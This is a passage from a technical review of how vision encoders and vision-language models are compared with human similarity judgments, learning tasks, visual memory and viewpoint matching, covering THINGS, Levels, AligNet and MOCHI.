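Scoring networks without fitting also has a drawback, because a network might have all the right features but give some of them the wrong weight, and an unfitted score would penalize it as if the features were missing. People also differ in how they weight features. Avitan and Golan accept that even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to match them without any adjustment. They recommend choosing triplets on which the candidate networks disagree, restricting the fit in ways that have some biological basis, and building better assumptions into the networks.

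Their percentages apply to these networks and the THINGS task, and they don't show how serious the problem is for brain recordings. An identification rate just under 80 percent is far better than 5 percent, so fitted scores from millions of judgments do carry information about their source. But in a real study, none of the candidates is the human visual system, and the method would still rank some network first even if all of them were badly wrong.

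### Same choice, different reasons

As with NIGHTS, a model and a person can make the same choice for different reasons. A person who groups things by kind and a network that groups them by colour will both pick the hammer as the odd one out from a cherry, a strawberry and a hammer. But given a cherry, a banana and a red ball, the person would pick the ball and the network would pick the banana.

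Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for the properties behind the choices of people and of VGG-16, an image classifier. They treated the network as if it were a participant. Its embeddings supplied answers to 20 million triplets, drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then used VICE to describe both sets of choices, so that the similarity of two objects is a sum over properties:

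s_ab = Σₖ w_ak w_bk

The weight w_ak is the amount of property k that object a has. No weight can be negative, so one property cannot cancel another, and most weights are close to zero. The method found 68 properties for people and 70 for the network.

Two experts looked at the images that scored highest on each property and labelled the property as visual (such as round or green), semantic (such as food-related), mixed or unclear. They did not know whether a property came from people or from a network. The properties that came from people were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. The same difference appeared in four other networks. It was smaller but still present in CLIP, which was trained on captions.

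Properties that seemed to match could also differ in detail. The best-matched pairs of human and network properties had correlations of up to 0.80. But on one property related to animals, some animals that scored high for people scored very low for the network, and the network gave high scores to cages and wire mesh. Animals often appear behind mesh in photographs, which may explain the link.

To find out which properties decided individual choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one property at a time for each of 10 million triplets and recorded how much the probability of the predicted choice changed. Semantic properties mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice based on quite different properties, yet these choices all count as fully correct in an accuracy score.

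The labels involve some judgment. The two experts, both from the researchers' laboratory, agreed on about 82 percent of them, but an automatic check based on a text embedding found the same pattern. The human data are harder to interpret, because the THINGS instructions told people to focus on the object, which may have encouraged them to think about what it is and ignore its colour. Mahner and colleagues call for more work on the effect of instructions. They also leave open whether people rely on visual properties when they first recognise an object and consider its meaning only when comparing it with others. If so, VGG-16 might resemble human recognition more than it resembles human judgments of similarity.

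### Judgments that depend on context

The limits of fixed similarities that Tversky's faces illustrated also apply to odd-one-out triplets. Suppose people pair a cart with a canoe when the third object is a dog, and pair the cart with the dog when the third object is a barrel. If similarities are fixed, the cart must be more similar to the canoe than to the dog, and more similar to the dog than to the barrel. Nobody could then pair the cart with the barrel when the third object is the canoe. Real people might, because the cart and the barrel could both seem to belong on a farm when compared with a canoe.

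THINGS is poorly suited to finding such cases, because a single answer to a triplet could be a lapse or a personal quirk. It does allow a rough estimate of how much they matter overall. Hebart and colleagues fitted 66 numbers per object to the human choices, which gives every pair of objects a fixed similarity. This model predicted 64.1 percent of new choices, against a ceiling of about 68 percent. The third object may have effects beyond competing for a place in the pair, but correcting for them could add only about four points on random triplets. These effects could still be important for triplets designed to bring them out.

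Born and colleagues' model takes a fourth image as context. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. They turned each trial into six triplets, each containing the two picked images and one of the six others, which counts as the odd one out. The central image serves as the context.

In their model, the similarity of a and b depends on the context c:

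s(a, b | c) = x_a · (A_c x_b)

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the embedding of the context image. If A_c leaves x_b unchanged, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity, because the embeddings have length 1. Otherwise, A_c can give more weight to some directions, such as those that separate animals from vehicles when the context is a deer. The table shows how often each version predicted the odd one out. The "fixed adjustment" applies the same fitted transformation in every context.

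| Encoder | No fitting (%) | Fixed adjustment (%) | Adjustment with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP (images with captions) | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| DINOv2, already tuned to human judgments | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, already tuned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT classifier, already tuned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Using context raised scores by 7 to 10 points over the fixed adjustment for every encoder, including those already tuned with AligNet on human-like similarity judgments.

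The result is less decisive about fixed distances than it seems. In the original experiment, people compared each image with the central one and were not asked which of three images was the odd one out. A model with fixed distances could use the same information by rejecting the image farthest from the central one. The comparison doesn't include such a model, because its fixed versions ignore the central image. Born and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their triplets, which assume that the two picked images are more like each other than like the third. A person could pick a deer-coloured dog and a horse-drawn cart to go with a deer without finding the dog and the cart alike.

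The experiment shows that a model needs information about what people are comparing the images with. It does not show that the similarity of two objects changes when the third object in a triplet changes. Testing that would require many people to judge the same carefully chosen triplets. THINGS has repeated judgments only for small sets of random triplets.

### What a high score licenses

A high zero-shot score on THINGS is good evidence that a model's own distances order everyday objects much as the average person's choices do, because nobody fitted the distances to those choices. A high score after linear probing supports only the weaker conclusion that a linear transformation of the embedding can predict people's choices. Such predictions are enough for uses like searching a photograph collection, but they don't justify calling the top network the best model of human vision unless simulations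 like Avitan and Golan's show that the data could have distinguished it from the other networks.

A model can get a high score of either kind without seeing as people do. The 66-number model of Hebart and colleagues takes no image as input, yet it predicts choices better than any network in the tables above. Each object has a single clear photograph, so a network could do well by recognising the object and using what it has learned about that kind of object. It could process contrast, shape or depth quite differently from a person without scoring much lower. Random triplets rarely contain three closely related objects, so even at the semantic level, a high score is weak evidence that a model and a person would agree on which of three birds is the odd one out.

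## Similarity at coarse and fine levels of meaning

The Levels dataset tests broad and narrow distinctions between objects separately, whereas THINGS mostly tests broad ones. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) first reported the dataset. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) then used it to test AligNet, a method for aligning encoders with human judgments.

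### Three kinds of triplet

Levels uses photographs from ImageNet. As in THINGS, people pick the odd one out of three.

| Kind of triplet | Where the images come from | Example | Human agreement (%) | Median response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Three different categories | A fox, a cat and a starfish | 61.9 | 3.25 |
| Fine | A single category | Three golden retrievers | 65.9 | 3.07 |
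| Boundary | Two from one category, one from another | Two golden retrievers and a teapot | 89.2 | 2.04 |

The fox triplet comes from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025). Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The data come from 473 people, who each judged 330 triplets, and five people saw each triplet. The instructions explained that a choice could rest on meaning or on appearance, whereas the THINGS instructions told people to focus on the object. According to the published methods, all three images in a fine triplet come from one ImageNet category, such as a single breed of dog. If so, fine triplets resemble those in NIGHTS, and they don't test how people relate one breed to another. (Born and colleagues' shorter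 report mentions different breeds as an example.)

Human agreement is the rate at which one person's answer matches the majority of the other four. A model's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the majority answer of all five, so it can be well above the human figure. Suppose 60 percent of the population would pick one image and the rest would split evenly between the other two. One person would match the majority of four others about 49 percent of the time, breaking ties at random. A model that always picked the popular image would match the majority of five about 77 percent of the time. On THINGS, where most triplets have a single answer, even a perfect model could not score much above the noise ceiling.

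### Good at boundaries, poor at relations between categories

The preprint of the AligNet study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), lists scores for encoders used without fitting. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 vision-language model that answered in words.

| Model and training | Coarse (%) | Fine (%) | Boundary (%) |
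|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP, matching images to captions | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINO, no labels | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2, no labels | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

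Every encoder scored highest on boundaries and lowest on coarse triplets. The large classifier, ViT-L, is the extreme case, with the highest boundary score in the table but coarse-triplet accuracy barely better than guessing. Its training probably explains both results, because it rewards separating categories but not placing related ones close together. The smaller ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

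The best training method also depended on the level. Models trained on labels scored highest on boundary triplets, and the two DINO models scored highest at the other levels. Born and colleagues, who tested a different selection of models, found that encoders trained on images and text matched people best on coarse triplets. Fitting may explain the difference. SigLIP, which is trained on images and text, also had the highest coarse score in the later data, 68.2 percent, after a linear transformation fitted to THINGS.

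Networks trained on EcoSet, which has 565 categories to ImageNet's 1,000, did worse than ImageNet networks on THINGS but about as well on Levels. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, the EcoSet version scored higher in six of twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets, although they describe the EcoSet networks as worse in most settings.

Broader labels might supply the relations between categories that narrow labels leave undefined. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* tested this by changing only the number of classes. The researchers used an existing network, such as CLIP, to embed all the ImageNet training photographs, and found the direction along which the embeddings varied most. They split the photographs at the median of that direction to get two classes. Splitting them again along the next two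 directions gave eight classes, so each label carried at most three bits of information.

Networks trained from scratch on these eight classes agreed with the THINGS judgments better than networks of the same design trained on all 1,000 categories. The labels reflected some of CLIP's knowledge, but hand-made labels based on simple semantic distinctions gave similar results. Strong agreement on coarse similarity may therefore require only a few broad distinctions, which a network can learn without learning to tell dog breeds apart.

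### How AligNet works

AligNet starts with a teacher, a large SigLIP encoder whose weights stay fixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings to the THINGS judgments, much as in linear probing. Ordinary probing treats each person's answer as the correct one. AligNet's teacher instead learns how people's answers would divide among the three images. Since most triplets have only one answer, the researchers estimated this division with a VICE model of the THINGS choices. For each triplet, the fit minimises

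Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the estimated share of people who would pick image k, and qₖ is the probability the teacher gives it. Suppose people would split 60, 30 and 10 percent. A teacher that predicts 80, 10 and 10 has a loss of 0.16, and one that predicts the split exactly has a loss of zero. A penalty keeps the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, so that images that were close neighbours mostly stay so. The fit raised the teacher's THINGS score from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a ceiling that this study puts at 66.7.

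The next step produces simulated judgments without human raters. The teacher embeds about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and a clustering program sorts them into 500 groups by similarity. Each of ten million sampled triplets contains two images from one group and one from another, and the teacher computes three probabilities for each triplet.

Finally, the researchers tuned other encoders, called students, on the simulated judgments. The loss is the same as before, except that it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's instead of the teacher's with people's. All the student's weights θ can change, but a penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖² discourages them from moving far from their original values θ₀.

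THINGS has so few images that, according to Lampinen and Greff, large models tuned directly on it quickly overfit and lose earlier skills. In the preprint's tests on two encoders, direct tuning nearly always made the encoder worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. It also produced lower scores on THINGS than AligNet did.

### Gains on similarity tests

Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned seven encoders and compared them with the originals on Levels, THINGS and three older collections of judgments. In two of the older collections, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects lay close together. In the third, they rated pairs from 0 to 10. Scores on all three are rank correlations with the human data.

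| Test | Seven encoders before | Seven encoders after |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.8–51.2% | 59.4–62.5% |
| Levels, coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Levels, fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Levels, boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% |
| Arranging pictures, first set | 0.04–0.49 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Arranging pictures, second set | 0.05–0.46 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Ratings across categories | 0.09–0.48 | 0.66–0.71 |
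| Ratings within categories | 0.22–0.47 | 0.45–0.52 |

The gains were largest on coarse similarity, where ViT-L went from the lowest score on Levels to the highest. Fine similarity improved less. DINO's score did not change, and no tuned model reached the figure for one person. The ratings within categories improved for animals and cars but showed no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and cars.

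After tuning, the encoders' uncertainty also more closely matched people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its probabilities were spread over the three answers, and people's by how long they took to decide. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two was at most 0.18 before tuning. Afterwards it was 0.4 to 0.5; the main text and the supplement give different figures.

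On BAPPS, the test of distorted patches, the scores of all five encoders changed by less than two points on each of the six sets, and most changes were well under one point. An encoder's agreement with people about the meaning of images can therefore improve greatly while its agreement with them about blur and noise barely changes. This is unsurprising, since AligNet trains the final embedding and the BAPPS test used the first five layers.

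### Few examples and unfamiliar images

To test learning from few examples, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings with one labelled image per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset, and raised DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds 2.7-fold. Tuning on NIGHTS had lowered DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds, though that test did not limit the classifier to one example per breed.

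Distribution shift occurs when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. In the BREEDS benchmarks, for example, a classifier learns to recognise dogs from some breeds and is tested on others. AligNet improved every type of encoder on all four of these benchmarks. It also improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. However, the SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on artistic renderings of objects.

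Most of the improvement in learning from one example came from copying a strong encoder on well-chosen triplets, and human judgments account for only a small part. When Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher not fitted to the human judgments in THINGS, students learned from single examples almost as well. The fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the differences were small.

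### Coarse agreement and features people can interpret

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested whether models that agree with people are also easier for people to understand, using CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and two supervised classifiers. It used sparse autoencoders to break each network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to wheels or to a certain texture.

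Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image, while others described the feature in words. A separate model scored how well each description fitted the images, and the researchers measured how closely people's descriptions agreed. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

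The correlations below are across the six encoders.

| Property of the encoder | Locating the feature | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on Levels, coarse | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement on Levels, boundary | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Agreement on Levels, fine | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Agreement on NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
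| Features confined to small regions | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the THINGS row and the last row are statistically significant. Interpretability thus correlated significantly with coarse agreement but not with fine agreement, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only six encoders, and the main results include 27 correlations, so p-values of about 0.03 for THINGS are not strong evidence. Encoders that agree with people on coarse similarity may also have more localised features, which predicted interpretability better.

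The finding also fits poorly with the Levels scores. In this study, people located the supervised ViT-B's features best and DINOv2's worst. The strong correlation with THINGS therefore suggests the supervised classifiers agreed with people relatively well. In the AligNet study, however, supervised classifiers had the lowest coarse scores and DINOv2 the highest. The two studies used separately trained classifiers, which may explain the conflict. Tuning one encoder with AligNet and measuring whether its features become easier to interpret would be a more direct test.

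### Is the gap only a matter of organisation?

AligNet's success suggests that encoders already contain much of what they need for human-like coarse judgments and merely give it the wrong weight in their distances. The preprint's comparisons allow a closer look. Here are coarse Levels scores, in percent, for six encoders under different treatments:

| Encoder | Unchanged | Linear transformation only | Tuned with an unfitted teacher | AligNet |
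|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| DINO | 52.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

For SigLIP and CapPa, a linear transformation did as much as the full method. A linear transformation adds no new information about an image, so these encoders must already have held the relevant distinctions. It helped the supervised classifiers by only five or six points, and they needed changes throughout the network. "Organisation" therefore describes the problem well for encoders trained with captions, but less precisely for classifiers, which may have had to learn something from the teacher.

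The human judgments mattered for coarse similarity, but little for learning from one example. With an unfitted teacher, no encoder in the table got above 58 percent, and DINOv2 got worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues also picked 200 pairs of same-category images on which two versions of ViT-B, one tuned with each teacher, disagreed most. When 49 people rated these pairs, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version and −0.12 with the other. The instruction to ignore superficial visual features favoured a model trained on judgments of objects, but each of the 49 people's ratings agreed more with the AligNet version.

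It is less clear how much of human vision this improvement covers. The teacher learned from odd-one-out choices, and the similarity tests use odd-one-out choices, arrangements and ratings, all of which record people's judgments of which pictures go together. The students also scored nearly the same, and on coarse triplets their scores were close to the teacher's 68.0 percent. The seven successes are therefore closer to one result about the teacher than to seven independent confirmations.

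A model can score well on human similarity judgments while learning much less than other models about objects. In a control experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network from scratch on only the simulated judgments. It did almost as well on THINGS as the tuned encoders. But with one labelled example per category, it classified only about 27 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP encoder of the same size.

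The tests of learning from few examples and of distribution shift are better evidence of wider benefits because they don't involve similarity judgments. But they measure accuracy, not how closely the models match people. None of them compares the model's guesses after one example with people's guesses after the same example, or tracks how either changes with more examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their models don't account for context or higher-order relations, which people use when they reason about what they see.

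## Learning and memory tasks with images

In a similarity judgment, people decide for themselves which features matter, whereas in a learning task the experimenter picks a feature, and the observer has to discover it by trial and error and then apply it to new images. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, give the example of an apple, whose colour, taste, shape or brand people can use to make a prediction about it. An encoder could place apples close to pears, as people do, and still represent brand too weakly for a learner to discover a rule based on it.

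### Two tasks with a hidden rule

Demircan and colleagues ran two online experiments with photographs from THINGS. In the category task, 91 people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with different tastes. On each of 120 trials, they saw one photograph, chose a dinosaur and learned whether the choice was right. They weren't told the rule. For some participants, one dinosaur wanted metallic things and the other wanted everything else. For others, the rule concerned food or animals.

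In the reward task, 82 people completed 60 trials, each time trying to pick the more valuable of two photographs. Each photograph's value, from 0 to 100, depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was, and people saw both values after choosing. No photograph appeared twice, so remembering earlier answers was not enough. People did better than chance very early in both tasks. The researchers excluded 7 people from the category task and 17 from the reward task for scoring below 50 percent, so the data underrepresent people who never found the rule.

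An encoder cannot learn a rule by itself, so the researchers added a simple learner to each one. Before trial t, the learner receives the embeddings and correct answers from trials 1 to t − 1 of one participant's session. In the category task, it looks for the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ −log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of image i, cᵢ is its correct category, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The learner then predicts the answer for trial t, and the whole fit starts again for the next trial. A similar linear method predicts values in the reward task.

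The penalty links this test to similarity. Suppose food lies 2 units from other objects along one direction of the embedding, and metal lies 1 unit from other objects along another. Separating metal by the same margin requires a weight twice as large, which makes the penalty four times as large. The learner therefore tends to learn a rule faster when it concerns features that contribute a lot to the encoder's distances.

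A further regression uses the learner's estimates to predict what the participant chose, right or wrong, on trials left out of the fit. The score is McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

Each L is the sum of −log of the probability given to each choice people made. Guessing scores 0, but a good model can score far below 1. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.8 on every trial and people choose that option 80 percent of the time, it scores only 0.28.

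Demircan and colleagues report no noise ceiling, which would be hard to calculate because each participant saw a different random series of photographs. Without a ceiling, the scores can rank encoders but can't show how far the best encoder is from matching people.

### What predicted people's choices

All but one of the 86 sets of embeddings predicted human choices better than chance, including those from language models that received only the object's name. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task.

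In the category task, 16 encoders, 14 of them CLIP models, predicted people's responses better than the features that defined the correct answers did. In the reward task, seven encoders did so, six of them CLIP models. CLIP must therefore share some of people's mistakes, possibly because the defining features describe kinds of object, whereas people and CLIP both respond to a particular photograph. For example, a steel chair may look metallic even if chairs in general do not.

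The table shows how properties of the encoders correlated with their fit to human choices, with both tasks combined.

| Property | Rank correlation with fit to people |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the features that defined the answers | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Separation between kinds of object | 0.29 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −0.32 |

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which embeddings vary locally. The researchers estimated it from the ratio of each image's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest is 2⁻ᵈ, which is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Lower intrinsic dimensionality was associated with better predictions, mainly among CLIP models and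 to a lesser extent among classifiers.

The effect of model size contrasts with the odd-one-out results, where bigger networks did not reliably agree more with people. Demircan and colleagues suggest that this is because learning is more cognitively demanding. But the CLIP models were also trained on the most images, from 400 million to 2 billion, so the correlations do not separate the effect of model size from the effects of training data or method.

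One comparison used networks with the same design, trained on the same images. CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions, predicted people's behavior better than SimCLR networks, which learn without text, and combining the two methods worked best. The SimCLR networks separated kinds of object better, were closer to the features that defined the answers, and had lower intrinsic dimensionality. All three properties were associated with better predictions across the full set of encoders, but they probably don't explain CLIP's advantage here. Captions may add information that the images lack.

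Making encoders more human-like in other ways did not reliably improve the predictions. DreamSim's tuning on NIGHTS made them worse. Results were mixed for gLocal, which fits embeddings to the THINGS judgments while preserving close neighbours, and for Harmonization, which trains classifiers to use the same parts of an image as people do.

### Correct answers built from similarity judgments

The hidden rules were based on the three most prominent of 49 features that Hebart and colleagues had derived from people's odd-one-out choices about THINGS objects. A model that agrees with people on odd-one-out judgments is therefore likely to represent the hidden feature strongly, learn the rule quickly and be right when people are right. For this reason, Demircan and colleagues expected their scores to correlate with THINGS scores, and they found a moderate correlation. Their tasks test whether a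 learner can use a feature, but only for features already known to matter in similarity judgments. A rule about another kind of feature, such as an apple's brand, would be a more independent test.

A follow-up suggests that learning and similarity scores can improve together. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) used four encoders, including the newer DINOv3 and SigLIP2. They trained a small network on 7,251 artificial tasks, using no human data. In each task, the network had to learn from feedback which image feature mattered. They then kept only the network's first step, a linear transformation of each embedding.

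The transformation improved predictions of human choices for all four encoders in the category task, but for only two in the reward task. It also improved the fit to THINGS for all four encoders and to Levels in 11 of 12 comparisons. Training on the same tasks without having to infer the rule helped less in most comparisons. So a single reweighting of the features can make an encoder more human-like on both kinds of test, which would be expected if the tests partly measure the same thing.

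*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) used VLMs' ratings of the similarity of natural objects in a standard model of categorisation to predict how people sorted the objects. The model's predictions were more accurate with the VLM ratings than with human similarity ratings.

### Learning new objects and categories

Learning tasks can reveal more when the correct answers do not come from similarity data. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked people to tell apart two unfamiliar computer-generated objects. Each image appeared for about a fifth of a second, with a new background, position, size and viewing angle. People guessed on the first trial, were right 65 percent of the time on the second, and reached 87 percent by the hundredth.

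Lee and DiCarlo compared these learning curves with those of 2,408 models. Each model combined a layer of an ImageNet network with one of seven simple learning rules, which all update the weights in the same form:

w ← w + βx

Here x is the embedding of the current image, and the rules differ in how they calculate β from the feedback. The choice of layer accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in how well the models matched people, and the choice of rule for less than 0.1 percent. The best 1 percent of models had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, not far above the 5 points expected from noise in the human data.

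Even so, Lee and DiCarlo could statistically distinguish every model from people. Many models matched or exceeded human accuracy by the end, but all were less accurate than people over the first five trials. People and models can therefore agree over 100 trials and still learn at different speeds. In a second experiment, learners saw only one image of each object before the test. The best models from the first experiment handled blur, noise, missing pixels and changes in size less well than people did. These networks are older than the encoders in the 2026 study, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

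Average accuracy can also hide opposite strengths. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Each category depended on an object's shape, size or surface pattern. The learners saw six pairs of examples, with one, three or all six pairs labelled. The table averages accuracy over these conditions and over pairs that were easy or hard to compare.

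| Feature that defines the category | Children (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 71 | 95 |
| Shape | 93 | 63 |
| Pattern | 88 | 85 |
| Average | 84 | 81 |

The averages differ by only three points, but children found shape easiest and size hardest, while the network showed the reverse. The comparison is limited because the network made 200 passes through its training data and received information about whether unlabelled pairs matched, which the children did not. Qiu and Leong leave the effect of pretraining to future work, so the results may not apply to encoders like CLIP.

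### Remembering and comparing pictures

*Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested visual working memory, the ability to keep in mind and use what one has just seen. The pictures show objects such as cars, faces and chairs on unrelated backgrounds. In the simplest task, people see two pictures in turn and say whether the objects match in a named feature, which can be category (both are cars), identity (both are the same car) or position in the picture.

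Other tasks require people to hold more in memory. In an n-back task, people say whether each picture matches the one n steps earlier. Interleaved tasks mix two comparisons in one sequence, and in contextual tasks the result of one comparison determines which feature matters in the next. Twenty people did each of 12 tasks, all built from the same 100 pairs of pictures. The researchers excluded people who scored below 65 percent, or below 60 percent on the hardest task.

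The score, called human consistency, is the correlation across trials between people's accuracy and the model's probability of answering correctly. It measures whether the model has trouble with the same trials as people, and it correlated at 0.94 with error consistency across models. When Bai and colleagues split the participants into two groups of ten, the groups' results correlated at 0.787, and the best models reached 64 percent of that.

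That percentage slightly overstates the models' performance, because the data from both human groups are noisy. A model that predicted each trial's true difficulty without noise would correlate at √0.787, or about 0.89, with either group. The best models reach about 57 percent of that.

Bai and colleagues trained small sequence networks on the tasks, with either encoder embeddings or symbolic descriptions of the pictures as input. When the network was an LSTM, human consistency was 0.452 for CLIP embeddings and 0.183 for symbols. Larger encoders did not increase consistency, which stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 across five versions of one encoder with 28 to 348 million parameters. Because these versions shared their training data, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than the correlation in Demircan and colleagues' results.

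The VLMs had no training on the tasks and answered each trial with one of two letters, for a match or a mismatch. They resembled people most on category trials, where their consistency with people was 0.39 to 0.58, higher than that of any trained network. On identity trials, their consistency was lower than that of every network trained on images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than people on all three features, but it made its mistakes on different trials than people did and had the lowest consistency of the VLMs on category trials.

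The identity result is weaker evidence against VLMs than it appears, because the trained networks, unlike the VLMs, had learned from other views of the same 64 objects. Each VLM also seems to have given a single right-or-wrong answer per trial, which makes its score noisier than one based on averaged probabilities. The VLMs' lead on category trials is more convincing, since they had both disadvantages there too.

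A VLM's answers also may not reflect memory in the human sense, because earlier pictures stayed in its input. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL often failed to make the requested comparison in 2-back and 3-back tasks. Its answers instead fitted a comparison tied to how recently an item had appeared.

### How much of memory a distance explains

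These tasks add to similarity tests because people's memory errors seem to depend on more than how alike two pictures are. Bai and colleagues tested whether pairs with higher cosine similarity were easier to call a match and harder to call a mismatch. Similarity explained only 2.9 percent of the variance in human accuracy with CLIP embeddings and 4.2 percent with DINOv3. Overall similarity predicts accuracy poorly here because two pictures can match in position and differ in everything else.

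Distance between pictures in a model's embedding space better predicts people's responses when they only have to judge whether they have seen a picture before. In *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) represent each picture as a point in a space derived from CLIP embeddings, and the remembered point drifts randomly over time. The model classifies the current picture as seen if it lies close enough to any remembered one. On three of four datasets, the model's prediction error was within 6 percent of the error from predicting one person's responses from other people's.

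Much of that success comes from people usually recognising repeated pictures. On photographs of materials, the model predicted 86.8 percent of responses, while a guess based only on whether the picture was a repeat predicted 86.6 percent. The model is still impressive because it isn't told which pictures are repeats. But its correlation of 0.53 with how often people recognised each repeated picture is a better measure of how well it accounts for differences between images.

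Demircan and colleagues' tasks mainly confirm what similarity tests show, while the other tasks give evidence of further misalignment. The strongest evidence is that all 2,408 models in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment started slowly, because the correct answers in that experiment did not depend on similarity judgments. The learner, rather than the encoder, could still be the cause. Changing the learning rule made almost no difference, but all seven rules adjusted a single layer of weights in the same basic way, and people may have faster ways to learn from a few examples.

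## Three-dimensional shape and viewpoint

In Lee and DiCarlo's learning experiment, people had to recognise unfamiliar objects from changing angles while also learning which was which. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests viewpoint change by itself. Its benchmark, MOCHI, measures whether an observer can tell that two pictures show the same object from different sides. This is a mid-level judgment because it depends mainly on shape.

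### Matching objects across viewpoints

Each MOCHI item has three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object. People either pick the image of the different object, or see one image and say which of the other two matches it. The benchmark has more than 2,000 triplets and 35,000 trials from more than 500 people. Some triplets are colour photographs of familiar or invented objects. Others show grey animals, chairs, planes and faces on unrelated backgrounds; everyday objects with no surface texture; or abstract shapes generated by a program.

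MOCHI's format resembles the THINGS odd-one-out task, but a THINGS triplet has no correct answer, and a model can often match people's choices using category alone. In MOCHI, the textureless objects in a triplet always belong to the same category, so knowing that all three images show chairs doesn't help. Overall similarity can even mislead. If two images show the front and back of one chair and the third shows the front of a slightly different chair, the two fronts may look most alike, but the odd one out is the second chair. Because MOCHI triplets have correct answers, a model can also score higher than people.

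Bonnen and colleagues gave each image to the encoder separately and tried several ways of turning the embeddings into an answer. The simplest is the zero-shot method that researchers also use on THINGS. The main scores come from a more accurate method, which trains a classifier to tell from the difference between two embeddings whether the images show the same object. For each triplet, they trained the classifier on a sample of the other triplets of the same type, such as other triplets of planes. This gave the encoders an advantage over people, who had only a few practice trials.

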